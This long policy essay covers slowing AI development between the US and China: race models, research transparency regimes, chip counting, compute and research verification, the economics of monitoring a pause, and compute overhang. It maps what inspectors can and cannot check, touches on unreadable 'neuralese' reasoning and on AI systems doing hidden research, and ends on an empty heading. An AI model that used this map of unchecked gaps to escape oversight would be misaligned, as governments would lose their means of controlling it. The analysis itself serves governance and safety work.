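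Faster detection can make cooperation harder for a while. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delay is very long, a company gains too little by stopping first, so both may race until disaster is certain. If the delay is short enough, both eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather the other stop first.

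Suppose each company thinks its rival might never stop. If confirming that the rival has stopped takes a year, waiting for confirmation means another year of danger, so a company may prefer to stop at once. If it takes a month, waiting adds much less danger, so both may wait and neither stops early. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only if detection is faster still, so that the rival follows soon enough. This mutual waiting arises at intermediate levels of trust. When trust is very low, the companies race no matter how well they can observe each other.

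### Sharing how systems are built

A company that reveals its capabilities or current work still leaves its rivals to do their own research, but publishing its methods lets them skip much of it. Nick Bostrom expected shared methods to bring competitors closer together, since they would then differ mainly in compute and data. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives two reasons why a closer race is more dangerous. A leader might need six months to install and test safety measures after the rest of the system is finished, and in a close race it would lose its lead by pausing. A safe system might also run a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one, and only a leader well ahead of its rivals could accept that handicap.

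The leader in the earlier example, with 12 months of work and a three-month lead, can bear a safety tax of 25%. If publication cuts the lead to one month, the leader can bear only about 8%. Publication may also reduce the tax, but the reduction has to make up for the shorter lead. A tax of 20%, or 2.4 months, would fit within the three-month lead but not the one-month lead.

Shared code could also weaken the defence that safe systems offer against dangerous ones. Bostrom points out that if many developers build on the same design, their systems may all have the same flaw. Several safe-looking systems would then be less useful as checks on each other than systems with different designs.

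Publishing methods makes it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI. Developers also have less reason to put speed before safety if they believe they will share the benefits even when a rival wins. In the race models, this amounts to lower enmity. Bostrom noted that early openness does relatively little harm, because the information would probably have spread before AI became dangerous anyway. But a developer that can stop publishing at any time has not made a credible promise to share the benefits of its later systems.

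These arguments against openness are strongest when a careful leader needs its lead to have time for safety work. If an agreement holds everyone back, the leader no longer needs the lead for this, and the main danger of publishing methods is that someone outside the agreement will use them.

### Sharing what is known about safety

Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. Outsiders may contribute more to safety than to capability. Developers get objective feedback on whether a system works but can easily deceive themselves about whether it is safe, so independent criticism helps them more with safety. Outside researchers may also care more about safety because they do not profit from the product.

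Outsiders often need to know how a system was built before they can judge whether it is safe. Ajeya Cotra led the work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered questions about the risk of losing control of their AI. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each question in advance by showing an obvious connection to that risk. METR could ask whether any model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, often called "neuralese", but could not ask the companies to describe their training in detail. All four companies said they did not use designs that allow neuralese. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

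Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When a wider group saw it, they raised many considerations that the first group had missed. Such a process works fairly well for known dangers but badly for unknown ones, because nobody can justify a question they haven't thought of.

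Cotra therefore argues that letting everyone see the research would make it much easier to choose rules and enforce them. Many companies say, for instance, that they do not want to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning. An auditor would struggle to enforce such a vague promise. With full access, thousands of outsiders could look at the training and object to anything that broke the spirit of the promise. Researchers at rival companies would be especially useful, since they have the expertise and a reason to expose each other's mistakes.

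Cotra concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditing, which METR is trying to develop. Her experience is good evidence that the present system leaves out too much, but it doesn't show that everything needs to be public. A larger group of auditors, free to ask open questions and talk to one another, could remove some of the same obstacles without companies having to publish their methods.

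### Four regimes and what they would leak

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project compared four ways to handle research under an agreement between the United States and China. All four let each government check that the other is keeping to the agreement, but they differ in what everyone else can see.

Under total research transparency, almost all code, methods and experiments at the most advanced projects are public, but model weights and much of the training data stay inside guarded data centres. These data centres limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything sent out, which makes the weights harder to steal. At that rate, a thief would need 18 days to send out a model the size of Kimi K3, even if they had the whole connection and nobody noticed.

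Filtered transparency puts the researchers and computers inside a secure area with auditors from both countries. Only finished model weights, reports approved by both sides, and the researchers can leave. Because people remember what they have worked on, the AI Futures Project expects most leaks to come from researchers going home. Its third option, algorithmic security, prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors inside and cutting off outside communication. The public would learn almost nothing and have to trust the auditors' verdict. The fourth option is to ban AI research that needs large amounts of compute. Inspectors would then only need to check how people use computers, since there would be no new large-scale research to examine.

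The table gives the project's rough estimates of what would leak to a covert project, and how much of the information relevant to safety decisions the wider world would get. The last two columns illustrate how long a covert project with 1% of an open project's compute would need before better methods let it build what the open project can build today. This illustration assumes that the covert project invents nothing itself, its hardware does not improve, and the leaked share applies evenly to each year's improvement.

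| Regime | New methods leaked | All usable progress leaked | Safety information available to the public | Catch-up time if methods improve tenfold a year | Catch-up time if they improve twofold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% | 3 years | 10 years |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% | 4 years | 14 years |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | 0% | 14 years | 47 years |
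| Halt to large-scale research | No new methods | Little or none | Little needed | Never, on these assumptions | Never, on these assumptions |

One of the project's later tables labels its first column as the share of methods defended, but the figures must be the share leaked. The project assumes that methods and data account for half of all progress and training compute for the other half, and that a leak of model weights gives away the compute half. Under total transparency, 67% of the methods and 10% of the weights leak, so the share of progress leaked is 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 38%. If 67% were the share defended, the result would be about 21%.

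The project's members stress that they are not security experts, so their ranking of the regimes is more reliable than the exact percentages. They estimate that going from total to filtered transparency would reduce leaked progress by 14 percentage points but also cut the safety information available to the public by 50 points.

The catch-up times suggest that slowing the invention of new methods can protect more than keeping them secret. A covert project needs ten years to catch up under total transparency if methods improve twofold a year, but only about four under filtered transparency if they improve tenfold. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that the two countries limit new methods and get most of their progress from more compute, which they can guard physically. The extra compute would also help offset the safety tax. If the two governments banned unreadable reasoning, for instance,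 developers could make up for the lost performance by training larger models.

Full transparency might make limits on unreadable reasoning easier to keep. A company that develops such reasoning today hopes to gain an advantage and fears that a rival will do it first. If everyone could see and copy its work, it would gain little by going first and would know if anyone else had started. Under filtered transparency, it might keep some advantage and would then have a reason to persuade regulators that the method was safe. According to the project, removing the advantage would only partly discourage this work, because many researchers enjoy inventing things whether or not it helps their employer compete.

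### Objections to full transparency

Full transparency worsens the free-rider problem in safety research because a developer that finds a better technique gets no private benefit from it. The AI Futures Project proposes large public subsidies, and also suggests a temporary patent on safety techniques that would let the inventor deploy more capable models for a time. The patent would restore the incentive, but it would do so by letting developers who do safety work take more risk, so subsidies look like the better remedy.

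Companies might also avoid research that could embarrass them. A developer that tests its models for deception today can keep a bad result private while it looks for a fix. If it had to publish everything immediately, it might prefer tests it expected its models to pass. Regulators could require certain tests, but they would have to know which ones to require, and open research is valuable partly because it finds dangers nobody expected.

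Lost intellectual property is mainly a political obstacle. Governments could compensate companies, or let them patent methods they have to disclose, but neither would restore the American lead. The US government would therefore have to believe the agreement was worth more than the lead, and Chinese restraint would have to be visible enough to justify that belief.

### How the safety tax decides the choice

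The safety tax can be high because a dangerous system is easy to build or because a reliably safe one is hard to build and check, and these two causes favour different kinds of openness. Publishing methods could be disastrous if anyone who knew them could build a dangerous system on modest hardware. But public scrutiny could prevent the worst mistakes if the main difficulty is finding out whether a system is safe.

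The figures below are invented, but they show how the answer changes. In each cell, the first number is the chance of a catastrophe caused by a covert project, and the second is the chance of one caused by a dangerous system that regulators approved by mistake. (Adding them slightly overstates the total.)

| Conditions | Filtered transparency | Total research transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems need much compute, and safety is hard to judge | 3% + 15% = 18% | 8% + 6% = 14% |
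| Dangerous systems need much compute, and safety is easy to judge | 3% + 2% = 5% | 8% + 1% = 9% |
| Dangerous systems need little compute, and safety is hard to judge | 10% + 15% = 25% | 25% + 6% = 31% |

The AI Futures Project recommends total transparency because it considers bad regulation a bigger danger than covert projects. This view corresponds to the top row. The evidence from 2026 supports half of it, that safety is hard to judge, even for the companies themselves. It is less clear whether a dangerous system will need much compute, because better methods keep reducing the amount required. An agreement could move from the top row to the bottom row within a few years unless it also slowed the invention of new methods.

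Both regimes are poor choices in the bottom row, where the case for halting large-scale research is strongest. A halt would at least stop new discoveries from making dangerous systems easier to build, although people could still use whatever was already public. The order in which developers disclose things therefore matters. They can open a closed research programme later if covert projects turn out to be a small threat, but they cannot take back methods that others have copied. It is better to disclose safety results and current conduct first, because they do much less to help others build a dangerous system.

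## What outsiders can verify

A promise to pace AI development reassures a rival only if the rival can check it. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. American and Chinese officials have also discussed an emergency channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

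Governments can check some promises far more easily than others. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It cautions that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. The table lists five possible promises, roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Promise | What outsiders would observe | Who would observe it | Readiness | What stays unchecked |
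|---|---|---|---|---|
| To hold no more than a declared number of chips | Chip production and sales, large buildings, electricity use | Chip makers, inspectors, intelligence agencies | Mostly existing methods | Small or well-hidden sites |
| To run no large training | What the chips in declared data centres are doing | Resident inspectors, later automatic devices | Inspectors now, devices in one to several years | Undeclared chips |
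| To do no restricted research | Staff, code, experiments, tips from insiders | Auditors, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies | Human sources now, automatic review later | Ideas and small experiments |
| To follow an agreed method | Training code and data | Automatic auditors in secure facilities | Mostly at the research stage | Whether the method works |
| To have built a system with safe motivations | Behaviour and internal activity | Nobody, conclusively | No accepted technique | The motivations themselves |

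### Counting chips

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats compute as a natural starting point because it is measurable and only a few companies have much of it. Counting compute also requires relatively little trust. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they need. A state can watch a rival's data centres by satellite without asking, but it needs permission to inspect them, and some other methods work only if there are rules about the chips themselves.

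Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding the chips that already exist. New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms produce the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and, if that failed, halt production.

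Existing chips are harder to find. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But identifying a chip's owner does not establish its location. A public catalogue of the largest data centres covers buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though its makers did not look for smaller sites.

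Satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Smaller data centres look increasingly like ordinary buildings, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container. If a state tries to hide its chips, inspectors cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

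Whether this is good enough depends on how much compute a violation takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would reach the limit in about three days, while a site with 16 would take five years. The draft therefore allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors can enforce that rule where they already have access, but no known method would find every larger cluster in the world.

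### How large a covert project could be

The AI Futures Project estimated how much compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States. Its 80% interval, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project. One branch of the group's *AI 2040* scenario assumes a smaller project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of about 200 million worldwide. That is 0.25% of all AI compute, or 0.5% of the half used for AI research.

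These are their authors' judgements. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects and say they remain substantially uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, puts the share of compute that investigators would fail to trace at 1.5%. It reports the team's calculation that a project with that much compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

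Smuggling provides a rough real-world check. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and larger than the covert project in the scenario. China had no duty to help enforce those controls, whereas under an agreement it would have to declare its chips and admit inspectors. Still, some smuggled chips may be hard to find when an agreement begins.

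A small share of the world's compute can be a large amount in absolute terms. On the assumption used above, 500,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10²⁴ operations in under an hour and a half. A share of 0.25% is reassuring if a covert project is dangerous only when it overtakes the open ones. But if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, a project with that many chips might still reach it, and the outcome would depend on whether safe systems elsewhere could contain the project's AI.

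### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether anyone is using them for prohibited training. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones alone. The ban is strict enough to cover a run the size of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Three other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, up to a thousand times higher.

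Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as living near the data centre, watching it with tamper-proof cameras and measuring its electricity use and network traffic. They could have some of the declared work rerun to see whether the results match. If doubt remains, they could switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this sufficient for declared data centres because a complete shutdown still works when subtler checks fail. But the same chips serve customers, so each shutdown stops legitimate work too.

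Automatic devices could avoid much of that cost. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres, in which devices called network taps record the data passing between chips. The owner keeps the records, and the inspecting country receives only a hash of each one, a short code that does not reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. Later the inspectors choose some records at random, and the owner has to enter them into an isolated facility that repeats the computation. The facility releases only the answer to a question both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work was permitted.

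Random sampling can make a small number of checks effective. If one record in a thousand came from prohibited work, inspectors who checked 5,000 at random would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one of those records, provided that the records were complete. Inspections can deter cheating if the chance of detection multiplied by what the cheater would lose if caught exceeds the expected gain. A 50% chance is enough if that loss is more than twice the expected gain.

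Kokotajlo's team expects such monitoring to be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the July interview with him, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and say monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for a $10 billion one. The figures depend on Kokotajlo's estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

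Estimates of when the technology could be ready also vary. Astral Codex Ten expects it in one to two years, though its author has recommended grants to groups developing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, finds that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Engineers still have to show that taps can handle the enormous flow of data between chips. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya calls for demonstrations and pilot projects, starting with data centres that run existing models but don't train any.

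### Policing research

The draft agreement also restricts research, because better methods would weaken its ceiling on training. The research restrictions are much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the inventions behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these inventions with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Experiments of that size would fit within the 16-chip allowance, so a country could obey the chip rules and still discover how to get more from each chip.

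The task is less hopeless because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers usually need more compute to find out which are worth using. It also helps that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort going into such research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

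Scher lists 28 possible verification mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find covert projects. Both are available now. The American financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards and grant asylum to informants and their families. It could also let member countries request short-notice inspections of any site in another member country, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, although no country has ever requested one under that convention.

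Known AI companies are easier to watch. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI agreement could similarly place auditors in companies. Software could scan the companies' code and experiments for prohibited work and alert human inspectors only when necessary. Inspectors could also review large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would keep a covert project from using its discoveries on large monitored clusters. Automatic review is less ready than human sources, because someone has to prove that it covers all the relevant work and that the reviewing AI is reliable.

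Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, particularly if AI systems learn to do the research themselves. If a project's researchers are copies of an AI, few people can inform on it. But monitoring AIs that do research in declared data centres raises fewer objections than reading people's messages. Such objections matter because governments could abuse many of these powers to spy on critics or suppress legitimate science.

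### Checking that a developer followed an agreed method

An agreement could also set rules for how developers train their systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company that builds monitoring tools, lists claims that outsiders might want to check, including that training follows agreed code and data and that the model in use is the one that passed certain tests. Checking the second claim would stop a developer from submitting one model for testing and running another.

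Verifying that a developer did what it claims is in one respect easier than policing a research ban, because the developer wants to prove its claim and nobody has to show that research didn't happen. But the checks require access to a company's most valuable secrets, and the techniques are immature. For example, researchers have proposed ways to confirm that particular data went into a model, but Scher does not consider them ready to use.

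Cryptography may help protect the secrets. Lawfare describes methods by which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to the other that it used the right program and data, while revealing only the result. A company could use these methods to show that its training did not reward or punish a model's written reasoning. This would turn the vague promises Cotra worried about into commitments an auditor could enforce.

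Even a perfect check would show only that the developer followed the method. Rivals would still have to agree that the method produces safe systems, and they could all be wrong about that.

### Why safe motivations can't be the test

Inspectors who verify nuclear arms agreements rely on physical measurements that experts from both sides can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nothing comparable exists for harmful behaviour in AI, and that methods for reading a model's internal activity do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Developers struggle to judge the motivations of their own systems. A rival has even less evidence, since it sees only what the developer lets it see and has reason to distrust the developer's choice of tests.

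Agreements have to limit what goes into AI systems, chiefly compute and research, because nobody can demonstrate that a system is reliably safe. Suppose developers plan 100 large training runs, of which 90 would produce reliably safe systems. Inspectors could stop only the other ten if they could identify them, but with only a compute ceiling they have to stop all 100. The draft agreement preserves access to current AI but accepts the loss of beneficial systems that would otherwise have been built. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

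A ceiling on training compute can favour dangerous systems. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁴ operations to train and a reliably safe one of equal capability takes twice as many, a safety tax of 100%. A ceiling of 1.5 × 10²⁴ would permit the dangerous system and forbid the safe one. To forbid the dangerous system as well, negotiators would have to set the ceiling below 10²⁴, and the higher the tax, the further that is below what a safe system needs. A developer that knew how to build a reliably safe system would deserve an exemption, but could not prove to its rivals that it knew how.

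### What inspection gives away

States rarely agree to limit arms races, even though these are costly. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle. Inspectors must learn enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which describes a seminar by Vaynman, explains that information gathered to monitor an agreement can also reveal a state's other capabilities or show where to attack it.

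An agreement is possible only if inspectors need to see less than a state can safely reveal. Chip counts probably meet this condition, since rivals can already estimate much of this information. Even so, rivals could use a complete list of data centres to choose targets.

The gap is harder to close for model weights, because anyone who copies them can run the system. An inspector who took a copy to check that a rival hadn't built a dangerous AI would then have the AI too. But weight files are large, so the limit of one megabyte per second on outgoing data, discussed earlier, would protect them fairly well.

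That limit does little to protect algorithms. A ten-page description of a new training method might take up 50 kilobytes, which could be sent out in a twentieth of a second, and an inspector could remember the main idea. Checks on research and training methods are therefore the most likely to require more access than a state can safely give, and they are also the checks an agreement needs most as methods improve.

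Better technology can reduce what inspectors need to see. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development could become about as manageable as those nuclear inspectors have overcome, but only with preparation. Governments would need affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an inspection system early, even if it is incomplete, with powers to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

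The United States and China could accept more exposure if the alternative looked worse. The draft agreement concedes that its inspections might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. Its authors consider both acceptable because they expect a race to superintelligence to be far more dangerous. A government that thinks the risk is much lower would probably not admit the inspectors.

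### The people who interpret the evidence

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the AI Futures Project's proposal for making cheating visible and giving it serious consequences, but objects that every monitoring instrument in it depends on people to interpret the evidence under great pressure. Somebody has to decide whether missing compute is an accounting error or a covert project, and whether a safety argument is sound or wishful. The essay notes that in the project's own disaster scenarios the monitoring usually works, but either regulators defer to companies or leaders explain away the warnings.

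False alarms make this worse. Suppose devices check a million computations a day and hardware faults cause one in a million to fail to match, giving 365 false alarms a year. If there is also one real violation that year, an official who dismisses every alarm will be right 99.7% of the time. But treating every mismatch as cheating would destroy the agreement. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends testing the system to learn what its ordinary faults look like, and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

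One reply to the objection is that Plan A relies on incentives rather than good character. Both sides would place new data centres where the other could destroy them, so a side that cheated would risk losing the compute that made cheating attractive. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts that this can make deliberate cheating not worth the risk, but argues that it cannot stop people from reading ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them. The paper proposes a shared code of conduct that includes a duty for people to tell the truth even when it is against their interests.

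A code of conduct seems a weak remedy for the pressures it describes, but correcting bad incentives is easier than uncovering hidden facts. Governments can replace a regulator who depends on the industry, protect officials who report bad news, and let each side's experts examine the same evidence separately. The draft agreement supports independent verification by the United States and China so that neither has to accept the other's reading of the evidence. These reforms would not help if nobody had recorded the evidence. They work best for chips and training runs, where anyone with access can check the facts. Even an honest and independent judge has too little evidence to determine what an AI system would do with real power.

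## How long an agreement to slow down can last

Finding a violation helps only if there is still time to respond, and that time can shrink even when nobody cheats. A pause in AI research does not stop countries from building data centres, so a country that begins to cheat in the third year has far more compute than it had in the first.

The agreements in the main proposals would have to last a long time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows for a halt that could last decades. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of Plan A, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

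*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long two rival countries, one six months behind the other, would find a pause worth keeping. The model covers the same stretch of development as Gan's model of three competing companies, ending with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

### Compute, capability and danger

Compute doubles every six months in the model, whether or not the countries are pausing. Each country divides it between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the stretch to 1 at the end, and grows at a speed of

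φ(*F*) × √(compute used for capability research).

Quadrupling the compute therefore only doubles the speed. The factor φ (phi), which represents how much AI helps with AI research, rises tenfold between the start and the end, so progress accelerates. At full speed, the leader needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and 3 for the second.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that makes every later system less dangerous. The hazard rate λ, here the chance of catastrophe per month, is

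λ = (*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of capability growth) × e^(−*S*).

The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of using a system of that capability. The term with *k*(*F*) is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Suppose each contributes 1% a month, or 2% in all. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds 1.03 to *S*, which would lower the total to about 0.7% a month. If development also paused, the second term would disappear, leaving about 0.36%.

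In Gan's simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 27% if both first pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, 7% if they pause for 24 months, and 2.3% if they pause for 36. If only the leader pauses for 12 months, the chance is almost as low, at 29%, but a longer pause would let the follower overtake it. The main benefit of an agreement is therefore a longer pause. All these figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the follower's development stays dangerous until the follower also finishes, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%.

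### How a follower catches up

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap in capability.

Diffusion closes a fixed share δ (delta) of the gap each month. Suppose the follower is 30 points behind and gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. It is then six months behind. If the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy, and when the gap is down to 15 points, diffusion supplies only 2 points a month. The follower needs

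ln(1 + 4/1) ÷ (4/30) ≈ 12 months

to draw level, twice its original lag. (The 4/1 is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research, and 4/30 is δ.) This simple version keeps the follower's own research at a constant speed. In Gan's full model that research accelerates, and Gan sets δ at 10.6% a month so that catching up still takes 12 months at the start of a pause.

While both countries keep to the agreement, the leader's visible advantage stays the same, but compute keeps growing. After two years each country has 16 times as much, so a secret project's own research would begin four times as fast. The project would catch up in 5.74 months, leaving the leader less than half the original time to discover it and respond.

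### What each side will pay to catch cheating

To see whether the countries would keep to a pause, Gan gives each outcome a value. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and control over the technology is worth a further 4, which the two countries share equally unless one cheats successfully. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Value |
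|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It cheats and the rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival cheats | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the agreement is a prisoner's dilemma. If a country can catch its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own development and both end up racing. The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth more to that country than waiting while its rival develops. Compared with keeping the agreement, a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

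A pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. If monitoring would expose a violation *m* times a month on average, the chance of exposure within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This reaches 32% when *m* is 0.383/*w*. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so the condition is

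27 × 0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5, or *w* ≥ 6.89 months.

Gan assumes that the leader has as long to respond as the follower needs to catch up, and that the leader can restart as soon as it finds a violation.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
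| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

By month 18.9 of the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the pause's value to both countries. Negotiators could plan for this by scheduling a restart before then or by requiring faster detection as the pause goes on. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation are fast enough at first, but by month 12 the follower would catch up before they found it.

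The agreement is fragile even before month 18.9. Racing also remains an equilibrium, so either country may race because it expects the other to. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a country that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a country that cheats anyway goes undetected 68% of the time. Reducing a cheater's chance of escaping detection to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, this would cost more than three times what cooperation is worth.

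### Which of these numbers are assumptions

The 18-month race and its 75% risk are assumptions borrowed from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them only "for the sake of example". Gan's model of competing companies uses them too. The six-month lag is the midpoint of the project's estimate that the United States leads China by 4–8 months, and the 12-month catch-up time follows its estimate that China would need about a year if the United States halted.

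Gan assumed values for the growth of compute and the cost of monitoring, and a fixed 12-month window for responding if the leader cheats. The values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The 75% figure affects the simulated benefits of a pause but not the date, month 18.9, which depends on the lower risks in the table of outcomes.

The model also assumes that a country is defeated once a cheating rival passes its frozen capability. Being passed matters if a temporary advantage is enough to win, for instance by making a successful attack possible. If the first to finish wins, the follower gains much less from cheating. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The conclusion that growing compute shortens the response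 window is therefore more reliable than any particular date for the end of an agreement.

### The compute overhang

Growing compute also makes a breakdown more dangerous. Tom Davidson raised this objection to Plan A in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026). Plan A restricts new AI methods from about 2030 while compute continues to grow. Davidson estimates from the project's figures that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033, and another 100 times as much by 2040. He compares this compute overhang to dry tinder piled up inside a city with a fire at its gates.

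The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make uncontrolled AI development about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster. In Gan's model, speed grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase makes development 10 times faster. The table shows how quickly a race that would have taken a year could happen after an agreement breaks down.

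| Breakdown in | Compute compared with 2030 | Duration if tenfold compute means five times the speed | Duration if speed grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 3.7 days |

These durations are probably too short. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take a fixed time, such as waiting a week to see how an experiment turns out. If such waiting makes up 5% of a year's work, the race would take at least 18 days, however much compute there is. But 18 days would still give governments very little time to understand what is happening and agree on a response.

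The overhang includes methods as well as compute. Under Plan A, companies may research and publish new methods that the participating governments then forbid anyone to use. A country that left the deal could start using them all at once. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough compute to race, and each would have more reason to fear that another might start first.

How much a failed agreement adds to the danger depends on what would have happened without it. If an ordinary race is already 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster race cannot be much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept AI from improving itself rapidly, and the risk was only 10%, a failed agreement could create the danger that governments signed it to prevent.

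### Mutually assured compute destruction

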